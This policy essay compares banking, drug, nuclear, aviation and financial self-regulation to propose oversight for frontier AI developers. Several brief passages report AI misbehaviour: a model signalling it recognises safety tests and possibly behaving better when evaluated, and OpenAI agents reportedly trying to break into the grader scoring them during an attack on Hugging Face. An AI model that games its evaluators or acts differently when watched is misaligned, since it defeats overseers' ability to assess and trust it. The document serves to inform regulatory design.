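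The test for an MRA is a little easier to meet. Examiners may write one if they could reasonably expect material harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, or if the bank has violated a banking law. They can still mention other weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which a bank is free to ignore. The Fed did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). The OCC also published its internal manual on MRAs for the first time, as Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) notes.

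Supporters argue that examiners had become preoccupied with paperwork. One told the agencies that a high percentage of findings had nothing to do with financial risk. Another complained that examiners were making policy privately, one bank at a time, when the agency should have written a public rule. The American Action Forum adds that banks often had to treat nominally informal findings as orders. SVB's own list gives these arguments some support, because the bank's managers had to fix problems behind 13 findings on computers and data that had little to do with why it failed.

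Opponents replied that once material harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it. They also argued that a "likely" test rules out action on improbable but enormous dangers, and that weak policies and procedures often appear before losses. The agencies rejected the last point as inconsistent with their experience. Basis Point Insight's *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision* sides with the opponents, arguing that management and risk culture are hard to measure but affect how a bank behaves under stress.

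The agencies believe their new test for an MRA could have dealt with SVB's problems in time. They say that throughout 2022 an examiner could reasonably have foreseen a large rise in interest rates and written a finding on that basis. That is true, but the old standard already allowed it. Examiners saw the weakness and did not write it up, partly because they felt they needed more proof. A cautious examiner could take the new rule as another reason to wait, because it requires examiners to rely on "objective facts and sound reasoning" and to connect each prudential finding with material financial harm.

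This test would work badly for AI, whatever its merits for banks. A 2% chance that a model helps someone build a biological weapon is not "likely", but few people would want the agency to ignore it. The banking definition also mainly covers harm to the bank and the insurance fund, whereas a dangerous model could hurt millions of people without damaging its developer's finances. An AI statute should count harm to the public and let examiners act on a smaller probability when the possible harm is greater.

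Because Congress had left a phrase undefined, the OCC and the FDIC could use the banking rule to narrow their own powers without a vote in Congress. This took about ten months from proposal to final rule. Drafters who want an AI agency's examiners to keep a particular power should write it into the statute.

### Resident supervisors for AI companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded outside evaluators "employee-like access" and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, responded by proposing that Congress create an agency, perhaps called an AI supervision office, to place a team of technically skilled government officials at each frontier developer. The officials would follow a model from its early design and could make the company correct problems they found. Hughes would limit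 the first law to model safety because he thinks Congress failed to regulate social media partly by trying to solve everything from privacy to teenagers' mental health.

Hughes would also borrow the Fed's annual stress test, in which the largest banks must show that they could survive a severe recession. An AI developer would have to show that its staff could override or shut down a system that had taken control of a power grid, a payment network or transport. The company would not see the scenarios beforehand, so it could not rehearse. Hughes says the Fed keeps its scenarios secret for the same reason, but the Fed has been moving away from secrecy. In October 2025 it published its proposed scenarios for the 2026 test and asked for comments. Banks wanted this because the results affect how much capital they must hold. AI developers would probably also ask to see their scenarios in advance,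 and a shutdown drill would be much less useful if the agency agreed.

Hughes's third proposal is to move lead supervisors to another company every three years. The OCC's limit is five years, and Hughes thinks AI changes too fast for that. He admits that bank supervisors have sometimes found risks without acting on them, and that the companies they watch can pressure them, a problem rotation is meant to help with.

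Rotating supervisors also has a drawback, as SVB shows. The Fed set up its new team in March 2021, and the team issued its first ratings 17 months later. A lead supervisor who needed that long to learn how a developer trains and tests its models would have about a year and a half to use the knowledge before moving on. The agency could stagger the moves so that only part of a team changes in any year. New supervisors should also not inherit a company's last rating, because inheriting one made SVB's new supervisors hesitate.

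Hughes rejects the FRONTIER Act's private assessors because the companies would hire them, and he notes that the bill does not provide for resident officials. Covering six developers would take about 120 officials, at the 20 per company that the Fed had approved for SVB. That number is manageable, but the agency would have to find people who understand frontier models and do not already work for the developers.

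### Missing accounts and models that recognize a test

The banking analogy is weakest on measurement. Banks keep their accounts in a common format and report them every quarter. They have also made bad loans for centuries, so an examiner can judge a portfolio of office loans by what similar loans lost in earlier recessions. Even so, examiners misjudged SVB. One of their standard measures made its deposits look stable because it excluded only certain types of unstable deposit and so counted SVB's large uninsured accounts.

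AI examiners would have much less to work with than bank examiners do. Developers run different tests and change them often. Nobody yet knows how a model's score on a test of biological knowledge relates to the chance of an attack, because there has been no series of such attacks to learn from. A developer could reasonably ask for the basis of a finding it disputed, and an examiner who felt the same burden of proof as SVB's supervisors might have no good answer.

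Unlike a loan, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being examined. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, an examiner can learn little from a good result about how it will behave in use. During their July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also tried to break into the "grader" that was scoring them, as Amodei describes.

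A resident examiner can get around part of this problem by relying less on formal tests. She can read records of how a model behaved in ordinary use, where there were fewer signs that it was being checked. She can also ask engineers about training problems that may never appear in a published report. These methods would not catch a model that misbehaves only in rare situations, or one whose goals stay hidden in ordinary use too.

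An examiner can also review a company's conduct, which does not require any agreed measure of AI risk. SVB had broken its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 its managers responded by changing their model's assumption about how long depositors would stay. This removed the breach on paper, but the bank still held the same bonds. A developer could do the same by making a test easier after its model had failed, or by raising the score that its own safety policy treats as dangerous. An outsider who sees only the final result would find that very hard to detect. An examiner with access to earlier drafts and messages could ask who made the change and why, and require the company to repeat the original test.

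The agency could develop the missing measures over time by using horizontal examinations from the start. Its teams would give every developer's models the same tests under the same conditions, keep some of the tests secret, and record any incidents that followed. After several years, the agency would know which results had predicted trouble. Until then, it would be safer for Congress to let examiners demand corrections based on reasoned judgment than to make them wait for the kind of loss record that exists for banks. Developers would have a quick way to appeal.

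## Blocking a release and stopping a system already running

An examiner's finding gives a company time to fix a problem, but the agency needs a stronger power when a dangerous product is about to go on sale or is already in use. Congress has created two such powers. Under an approval system, a company may not sell its product until the agency agrees. A stop order lets the agency halt a product after it has gone on sale.

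The choice between requiring approval before release and stopping a product afterward matters most when nobody is sure how dangerous the product is. An applicant for approval carries the burden of proof, so weak evidence keeps the product off the market. If the agency has to prove the danger instead, weak evidence leaves the product on sale. Suppose experts put the chance that a new AI model will help someone build a biological weapon between 0.1% and 5%, and they can't narrow the range. A developer that has to prove the chance is below 1% will fail, and the model will stay in the laboratory. An agency that has to prove the chance is above 1% will also fail, and the model will go on sale.

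### How drug approval changed sides

Congress has tried both allowing new drugs to be sold unless the FDA objects and barring them until the FDA approves. It took the first approach in the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which it passed after a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 people. A company had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected.

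In September 1960, the drug company Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the application incomplete. Each time Merrell sent more material, she found it incomplete again, which restarted the 60-day review period. Merrell withdrew the application in March 1962, after doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. The United States largely avoided a disaster because Kelsey had persisted.

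Congress reversed the default that October, and a company now has to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug. In addition to showing that the drug is safe, the company must provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. The FDA also applied the effectiveness requirement to drugs it had cleared since 1938, and eventually judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective.

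The FDA's approval requirements led to fewer new drugs and longer waits. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half since 1962, though critics replied that the decline had started before then. By the late 1980s the FDA typically took about two and a half years to review an application, and AIDS patients were protesting outside its offices.

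In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and spend the money on reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide most standard applications within 12 months (later ten) and most urgent ones within six. By the late 1990s the typical review time had fallen to about a year, and most of that drop probably came from the extra staff. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug is not automatically approved, so the burden of proof stays with the company.

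Deadlines may still have affected the quality of decisions. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. If the finding was right, time pressure led reviewers to approve some drugs they would otherwise have examined for longer.

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Most of that time goes into trials on patients, and the FDA's review comes only at the end. AI developers can run many of their safety tests in days, so an AI agency could ask for a lot of evidence without causing nearly as long a delay.

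After approval, the burden of proof moves to the FDA. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, on early evidence and on condition that the company run a larger trial. In 2019, that trial found no benefit. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the drug in October 2020, but the company contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. Congress has shortened the procedure for withdrawing drugs approved on early evidence. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend any drug immediately as an "imminent hazard", but secretaries have hardly ever done so.

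### What one reactor design cost

The NRC also puts the burden of proof on the applicant, so it can reject a reactor without finding that it is dangerous. In January 2022 it turned down a reactor proposed by the startup Oklo because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems.

NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent much longer in the process and succeeded:

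| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2008 | NuScale begins discussing its design with NRC staff |
| December 2016 | It applies for certification of a 50-megawatt reactor |
| August 2020 | NRC staff finish their safety review |
| January 2023 | The NRC certifies the design by issuing a rule |
| November 2023 | NuScale and its first customer, a group of western utilities, cancel their project |
| May 2025 | The NRC approves a 77-megawatt version |

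NuScale says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its 2016 application, which ran to about 12,000 pages. Even with certification, a utility would still have needed a license for its site before it could build.

The ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed with bipartisan support in 2024, cut the NRC's fees for developers of advanced reactors and directed the agency to license them efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power. It also set an 18-month target for reviewing certain reactors at existing nuclear sites. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and to review all its rules and guidance. More than 25 rulemakings have followed, according to Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026).

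Critics worry that the administration wants the NRC to stop checking rather than check faster. E&E News' *DOGE told regulator to ‘rubber stamp’ nuclear* reports a remark that a representative of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, made at a May 2025 meeting. An NRC spokesperson replied that the agency was working quickly to carry out the President's orders. ProPublica reports that career experts have been forced out while the agency rewrites thousands of pages of regulations "at a sprint". AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects that the White House told the NRC to consult the Defense and Energy departments on radiation limits, although both have reasons to want reactors quickly.

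The NRC also has fewer people to meet the deadlines. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that it lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to the Washington Examiner's *The man leading Trump’s nuclear renaissance*. Some of those who left had decades of licensing experience. Vacancies on the commission may also slow its work. The Breakthrough Institute, a policy group that favors nuclear power, estimates that a full five-member commission works almost twice as efficiently as one with three members, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s overhaul of Nuclear Regulatory Commission spurs fears of more delays*. Burns, Ahn and colleagues also want more reactors built quickly, but they argue in *Trump is Gutting the NRC. Nuclear Deployment Will Face the Consequences* that this requires a regulator the public trusts.

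NuScale's second approval took less than two years and came only six days after Trump signed his order, so the order can't have caused it. NRC staff already knew the design and could work faster.

### Did the NRC block nuclear power?

In 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, proposed an AI agency like the NRC. Blake Scholl, founder of the supersonic aircraft company Boom, replied that the NRC had blocked nuclear power. Comparisons like Khanna's have become fairly common. An interview in Bucks County Beacon includes the argument that electricity, nuclear energy and aviation each have a federal regulator, so AI should have one stronger than the current Commerce Department body.

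Scholl has some good evidence. The NRC opened in 1975, and no reactor whose builder applied for permission after that date produced power until 2023. After the Three Mile Island accident, the agency tightened its requirements while dozens of plants were under construction, and companies had to redo finished work. Also, few startups could raise a sum like NuScale's half a billion dollars.

But the NRC can't have been the only obstacle, because companies often got its permission to build reactors and then didn't build them. Between 2012 and 2018 it issued licenses for 14 large reactors. Two now operate, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Utilities in South Carolina abandoned another two in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and the owners of the other ten never started construction. Natural gas had become cheap, and electricity demand was barely growing.

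The NRC licensed the Vogtle reactors in February 2012. They started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The builders had started work before finishing the detailed design, factories delivered faulty parts, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. The NRC had also already certified NuScale's design when the company's customers dropped their project, after its estimated cost rose to $9.3 billion.

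The earlier collapse had several causes as well. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, before the NRC existed. Interest rates then rose above 10%, which is ruinous for a plant that takes ten years to build and earns nothing until it is finished. MIT researchers found in 2020 that falling productivity on building sites explained much of the increase in the cost of American plants, and safety requirements only part of it.

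So the evidence supports the claim that the NRC made reactors slower and more expensive to build, which is a weaker claim than Scholl's. The agency's effect may be larger than the evidence shows, since nobody can count the companies that never applied because they expected a long and costly review.

His worry is more convincing for AI than for nuclear power. NuScale's first safety review took three and a half years, which a reactor's owner can survive because the reactor runs for 60 years or more. Rivals overtake an AI model within months, so a review that long would amount to a ban, even if the agency eventually approved every model.

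### Aircraft, cars and AI models

Amodei prefers a comparison with "cars, airplanes, or drugs" and names the FAA as the agency to copy. He wants the government to require technical testing and auditing of frontier models, and wants their release "blocked or reversed" if they fall short of high safety standards. Commerce issued its order against his company's models two days after he published the essay.

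His three examples are regulated differently. Makers of drugs and airliners need approval before they can sell them. Carmakers certify for themselves that a new car meets federal standards, and the regulator mostly acts afterwards, through recalls. The analogy therefore doesn't settle a drafter's main choice, which is whether the agency should approve AI systems before release or act afterwards.

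Anthropic's proposal falls between the two. Quartz reports that it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. These companies would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results and have an independent evaluator review them. The government could then block a model if it determined, in light of that review, that the risk was unacceptable. Testing would be compulsory, but the burden of proof seems to stay with the government. A developer with inconclusive test results could apparently go ahead, whereas an aircraft maker in the same position gets no certificate.

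The FAA also has standards to test against, which come from about a century of accidents and are very specific. An engine maker, for example, has to fire dead birds into a running engine. Certifying a completely new aircraft typically takes five to nine years. Amodei recognizes that AI has no such standards. He writes that when a company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that matter little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He gives this as the reason Anthropic asked only for transparency laws until 2026.

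Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own dominance. The size limits partly address this concern, because a startup would be exempt. But a rival that had just crossed the threshold would have to pay for tests that Anthropic already runs, and the official tests might closely resemble Anthropic's.

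### Three emergency orders

An approval system cannot deal with a danger that appears after release, so each of the older regulators can also act quickly. In the three cases below, the agency acted without first taking the usual public comments.

| | FAA grounds the 737-9 | SEC bans short selling | OSHA requires vaccines or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A panel blew out in flight on January 5, 2024 | Bank shares fell after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on September 15, 2008 | President Biden announced the plan on September 9, 2021 |
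| Legal standard | An unsafe condition likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design | An emergency, and an order needed to keep or restore orderly markets | A "grave danger" to employees, and a standard needed to protect them |
| Time to act | 1 day | 3 days | 57 days |
| Who was covered | 144 aircraft registered in the United States | 799 companies at first, later about 1,000 | 84 million workers |
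| How it could end | Each aircraft passes an inspection | Expiry after 30 days at most | Expiry after six months |
| Later review | Public comments after the fact | Studies by economists | Supreme Court stay after 69 days |

Defense-Aerospace's *Boeing 737-9 MAX Grounded Amid Renewed Concerns about Manufacturing Quality* (2024) reports that Alaska Airlines grounded its 65 aircraft of this type immediately after the accident involving a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit. The next day the airline returned 18 of them to service because mechanics had recently inspected their door plugs, according to Flightradar24. The FAA's order then grounded those 18 as well.

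The FAA issued an airworthiness directive after one accident, without knowing or needing to know its cause. A month later, investigators reported that bolts meant to hold the plug were missing. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) cites the risk of injury or loss of control as the reason for issuing the directive before taking public comments, which the FAA then invited until March 4.

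The FAA estimated that the inspection would take up to eight hours of work and cost $680 for each aircraft. Agreeing on how to do it took much longer. The FAA's order required a method that the agency had approved, and it had not approved one yet. Boeing sent a proposal on January 8, and the FAA accepted the final instructions on January 24, so most of the grounding passed before there was an approved inspection that could end it. An AI agency that orders a model offline will face the same problem unless it knows in advance what a developer must do to bring the model back online.

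**The short-selling ban.** A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. In September 2008 many people blamed short sellers for driving down the price of bank shares. The SEC used a section of its founding act that lets it change almost any trading requirement "in an emergency" to ban short sales of financial companies' shares. The ban took effect immediately and was to last ten business days, which the agency could extend to at most 30 calendar days (SEC 2008).

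Traders had only hours to adjust. After three days, the SEC amended the order to exempt some traders who needed short sales for their normal work, and it handed the list of protected companies to the stock exchanges. The SEC extended the ban once, and it ended on October 8.

*Market Declines* (Battalio, Mehran and Schultz, 2012) found that financial shares fell by more than 12% during the short-selling ban and stabilized soon after it ended. Combining its own figure with an earlier estimate, the paper put the added cost of trading at more than $1 billion. The price fall alone does not prove that the ban failed, since shares might have fallen further without it. The paper cites better evidence from a study of 30 countries. In the United States, the protected shares did better than the rest of the market, but Congress was then preparing a bank rescue. In countries that banned short selling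 without a rescue, the protected shares did about as well as the others.

SEC chairman Christopher Cox came to agree. "The costs appear to outweigh the benefits," he told Reuters, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *SEC’s Cox Looks Back In Anger* (2008).

In *Regulatory Politics and Short Selling*, Sirri examined why the SEC issued a burst of emergency rules that year, when he ran its trading and markets division. He found no new evidence in the record that the existing rules were failing. The SEC had mostly cited the need for "confidence". Congressional leaders had been pressing it to act for months, and the day before the ban Senator John McCain, then running for President, had called for Cox to lose his job. The legal standard was loose enough to let the SEC act on that pressure.

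**The vaccine-or-test standard.** OSHA can issue an emergency standard without taking comments if it finds a "grave danger" to employees. In November 2021 it told employers with at least 100 employees to require either COVID-19 vaccination or weekly tests and masks. OSHA had used this power only nine times before. Six of those standards went to court, and judges fully upheld only one.

In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), six Supreme Court justices stayed OSHA's COVID-19 standard because they thought Congress had let the agency regulate only dangers at work, and people could catch the virus anywhere. The justices did not dispute that the virus was a grave danger. They said OSHA could still have protected laboratory staff who handle the virus, or people in especially crowded workplaces. OSHA withdrew the standard on January 26, 2022, according to Safety+Health's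 *Supreme Court halts OSHA’s ETS on COVID-19*.

Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan (2022), dissenting in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor*, replied that OSHA has always regulated dangers, such as fire, that also exist outside work. They pointed out that Congress had ordered the agency to act against new hazards, and they cited OSHA's estimate that the standard would save over 6,500 lives in six months. Their argument is strong, but a drafter should assume that the Court will reject it again. The same day, the Court allowed the narrower vaccine requirement for health workers, which rested on a statute about patients' health and safety.

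OSHA's two-month delay also made it harder for the agency to claim an emergency. But the SEC acted in three days and still made a mistake, so speed does not explain which order worked. The FAA's order worked because it dealt with a known part on a known type of aircraft and each owner had a way to end the restriction.

An AI statute could copy that fairly closely. "The same design" would mean every product built on the same underlying model, since a flaw in one is likely to exist in the others. The agency would have to name the dangerous capability or behavior it had found, so it could not issue an order based on general alarm. It would also have to publish, within a few days, the test a corrected model must pass.

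Congress shouldn't rely on lawsuits to correct a bad emergency order. The short-selling ban lasted 20 days and Commerce's restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18, and few judges decide a case that fast. An expiry date limits the damage, and Congress could also require an outside body to study the effects of every emergency order within six months.

### Danger before release

A product can be dangerous before it goes on sale, though approval systems assume that the danger begins only then. Before Merrell gave up seeking US approval for thalidomide, it had supplied tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients, which the law allowed with very little supervision. Today a company has to tell the FDA before it first tests a drug on people, then wait 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. Aircraft makers also need a special FAA certificate before they can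 fly a prototype.

AI developers use new models internally, sometimes for months, before releasing them to customers. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. One of the four risks in Anthropic's proposal, AI that speeds up the development of more dangerous AI, would arise mainly inside AI companies.

The longer of the two draft mandates would cover none of this. It lets the commission delay or prohibit the "release" of a model, and a model that only the developer's staff can use has not been released. Proposals that refer to "deployment" have the same weakness unless they define the word to include internal use.

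A remedy modeled on the drug trial rule would require a developer to notify the agency before first using a covered model internally on a large scale. The developer could proceed after a short wait unless the agency objected. Developers would complain, with reason, that they produce too many versions of a model during training to file a notice for each one. Congress could require notice only when a model first gets unsupervised access to the internet or to the code used to build its successor. Staff could still test earlier versions in isolation without notifying the agency.

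### Weights that anyone can copy

A stop order is easier to carry out for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers than for an aircraft. The developer can switch the model off in minutes, as Anthropic did in June, and can often move its customers to an older version, an option that an airline with 65 grounded aircraft does not have. The agency could require developers to keep the previous version ready so that a hospital or bank does not lose a tool it depends on.

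A stop order accomplishes much less if the developer has published the weights. The FAA sent its emergency directive to every known American owner and operator of the aircraft, but nobody keeps a list of the people who have downloaded a model, and each of them can make more copies. The agency could order the large hosting sites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running them, but this would inconvenience ordinary users far more than a determined attacker, who would keep a private copy. Theft of the weights creates the same problem, which is why Anthropic's proposal also requires developers to protect them.

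Congress could therefore set the burden of proof according to how easily a release can be reversed. A developer that keeps control of its model could release it unless the agency objected within, say, 30 days, much like the drug rule of 1938. The agency would need the power, which Kelsey used, to restart that period when an application is incomplete. A developer that wanted to publish the weights of a covered model would first have to show that the model was safe enough and get approval, because published weights can't be recalled.

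That second rule would have drawbacks. Outside researchers can study a published model much more closely than one they reach over the internet, and small companies can adapt it without paying the developer or worrying that the developer will change it. The rule would also bind only developers within reach of American law. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 from China, and an American agency could not have stopped it. If a dangerous model were released that way, the government could only restrict its use in the United States and help the likely targets defend themselves.

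## Using private inspectors and self-regulatory bodies

An agency that can block a model needs people who know how to test one, and most of those people work for AI companies. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Private bodies can pay that much and can often change their rules faster than an agency can, and many of their staff have worked in the industry. Congress has therefore given them part of the work of regulating finance, electricity, aviation and horse racing.

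A private inspector may favor the companies it inspects. That risk depends largely on who picks the inspector and who pays it.

### Three arrangements

A **self-regulatory organization** is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. The best-known is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. The table compares FINRA with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, and with the unit at Boeing that approves aircraft designs for the FAA.

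| | FINRA | Accounting oversight board | Boeing's unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the checking | Staff of a private nonprofit | Staff of a private nonprofit | Boeing employees |
| Who picks the people in charge | FINRA's members and board | The SEC | Boeing |
| Who pays | Brokerage firms | Listed companies and brokers | Boeing |
| Government check | SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | SEC approves rules and budget and reviews penalties | FAA supervises the unit and can take work back |

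A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join FINRA. When FINRA wants a new rule, it sends a proposal to the SEC, which takes public comments and must decide within 240 days. If it misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court, a route laid out in *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026). FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry.

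Even so, critics say FINRA is too lenient. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but used it on no firms in the first year. A consulting firm that works with securities lawyers counted at least 13 that deserved the label.

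Some Republicans in Congress want to move FINRA's powers to the SEC. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* reports doubts that the SEC could handle the extra work, because FINRA conducts thousands of examinations a year and the SEC recently lost hundreds of employees.

Congress created the accounting oversight board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Until then, accounting firms had reviewed each other. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Andersen announced that it had passed a review by its rival Deloitte.

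The new board has five members, and only two may be accountants. It writes auditing standards, inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine them. Congress still lets listed companies choose and pay their own auditors, so the conflict of interest remains, and the board watches for its effects. In 46% of the audits its inspectors checked in 2023, the auditor had signed off without enough evidence. The inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

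The accounting firm KPMG cheated on its inspections by hiring people from the oversight board, who obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to check. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for those audits. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by hiring an assessor who knows which secret tests its next model will face.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

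The FAA used to appoint individual Boeing engineers to do work it delegated, and they reported to FAA staff. Since 2009, Boeing has run its own unit for this work, and Boeing managers have picked its members. By the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 oversaw them. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told senators that doing all the delegated work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

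The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single external sensor, so one faulty reading could trigger it.

Boeing initially had 87 plans to carry out to show that the MAX met safety standards, and the FAA let Boeing's unit approve the work under 28 of them. By November 2016, the FAA had handed over approval of the work under 79 of 91 plans, and the unit was responsible for the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

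FAA officials who needed to understand MCAS did not learn some important facts about it. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four members of Boeing's unit knew about the session, but congressional investigators found no sign that any of them told the FAA.

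In 2016 Boeing changed its MCAS software so that it could move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and could activate at low speed. Some FAA test pilots knew about the changes, but the officials who decided what airline pilots had to learn did not, and they agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived these officials, although a jury acquitted the more senior one of fraud.

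Members of the unit also had reason to keep quiet. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA's emergency directive of November 7 told pilots how to respond. On December 3, FAA staff estimated that without a change to the software, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, or about one every three years. That estimate already assumed that about 99 in 100 crews would handle the fault correctly.

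The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, MCAS brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA followed on March 13 and kept the MAX grounded for 20 months.

Delegation helps explain why the FAA understood MCAS so poorly before the first crash, but not the December decision to keep the MAX flying. Government staff had made the estimate, and government officials had it when they decided. An AI agency that did all its own testing could make the same mistake.

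In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA must now approve the people Boeing picks for its unit, and Boeing supervisors face penalties if they interfere with those people. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on a new critical system.

### Who should choose and pay the inspector

Boeing chose and paid the people who approved its designs. To find out how much this kind of arrangement matters, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They let some companies pick their own inspectors, assigned inspectors to others at random, and then checked the results from both groups.

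Factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The trial covered 473 factories over two years. About half continued as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers repeated the measurements at some of the factories in unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

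Auditors hired by the factories reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't.

Pollution fell too, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the biggest cuts at the dirtiest factories. The drop was fairly modest, but it came without any change in the legal limits. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly when the factory wasn't their client, so it is hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest firms.

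The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the pay or the repeat measurements. Factory emissions are also easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. An AI agency can still copy the repeat measurements by rerunning the assessor's test on the same model and checking whether the results match.

*How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) discusses the Gujarat trial alongside the credit-rating agencies, whose failures contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid these agencies to rate their bonds. AI legislation is moving toward the same arrangement. A new Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and a draft bill that Anthropic shared with lawmakers would let companies pay the evaluators who check their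 models, as Ramzanali and Lenhart report. The evidence from Gujarat suggests it would be much better for developers to pay a fee to the agency and for the agency to assign the auditor.

### How much power a private body can hold

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot let a private body use government power without a public agency in control. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised coal law because the industry's boards could only propose prices and a federal commission set them.

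The justices used the same reasoning in 2025, when they upheld the FCC's telephone subsidy fund. A private company calculates how much the fund will need, but the FCC makes the decision.

A small drafting mistake can get a self-regulatory scheme struck down, as happened in horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write national safety rules for the sport and required the FTC to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute. A federal appeals court struck this arrangement down in 2022 because the FTC could not reject a rule just because it thought the rule was bad. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC power to change the authority's rules, and two other appeals courts upheld the amended law. Disputes over the authority's enforcement powers continued.

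FINRA has also had to defend its enforcement powers. When it tried to expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities, Alpine sued. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes Alpine's argument that either FINRA is private and Congress has given it too much power, or it is part of the government and its hearing officers were not appointed as the Constitution requires.

In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before any government official looked at the case. But the court let FINRA's hearing go ahead and did not decide whether FINRA as a whole is constitutional.

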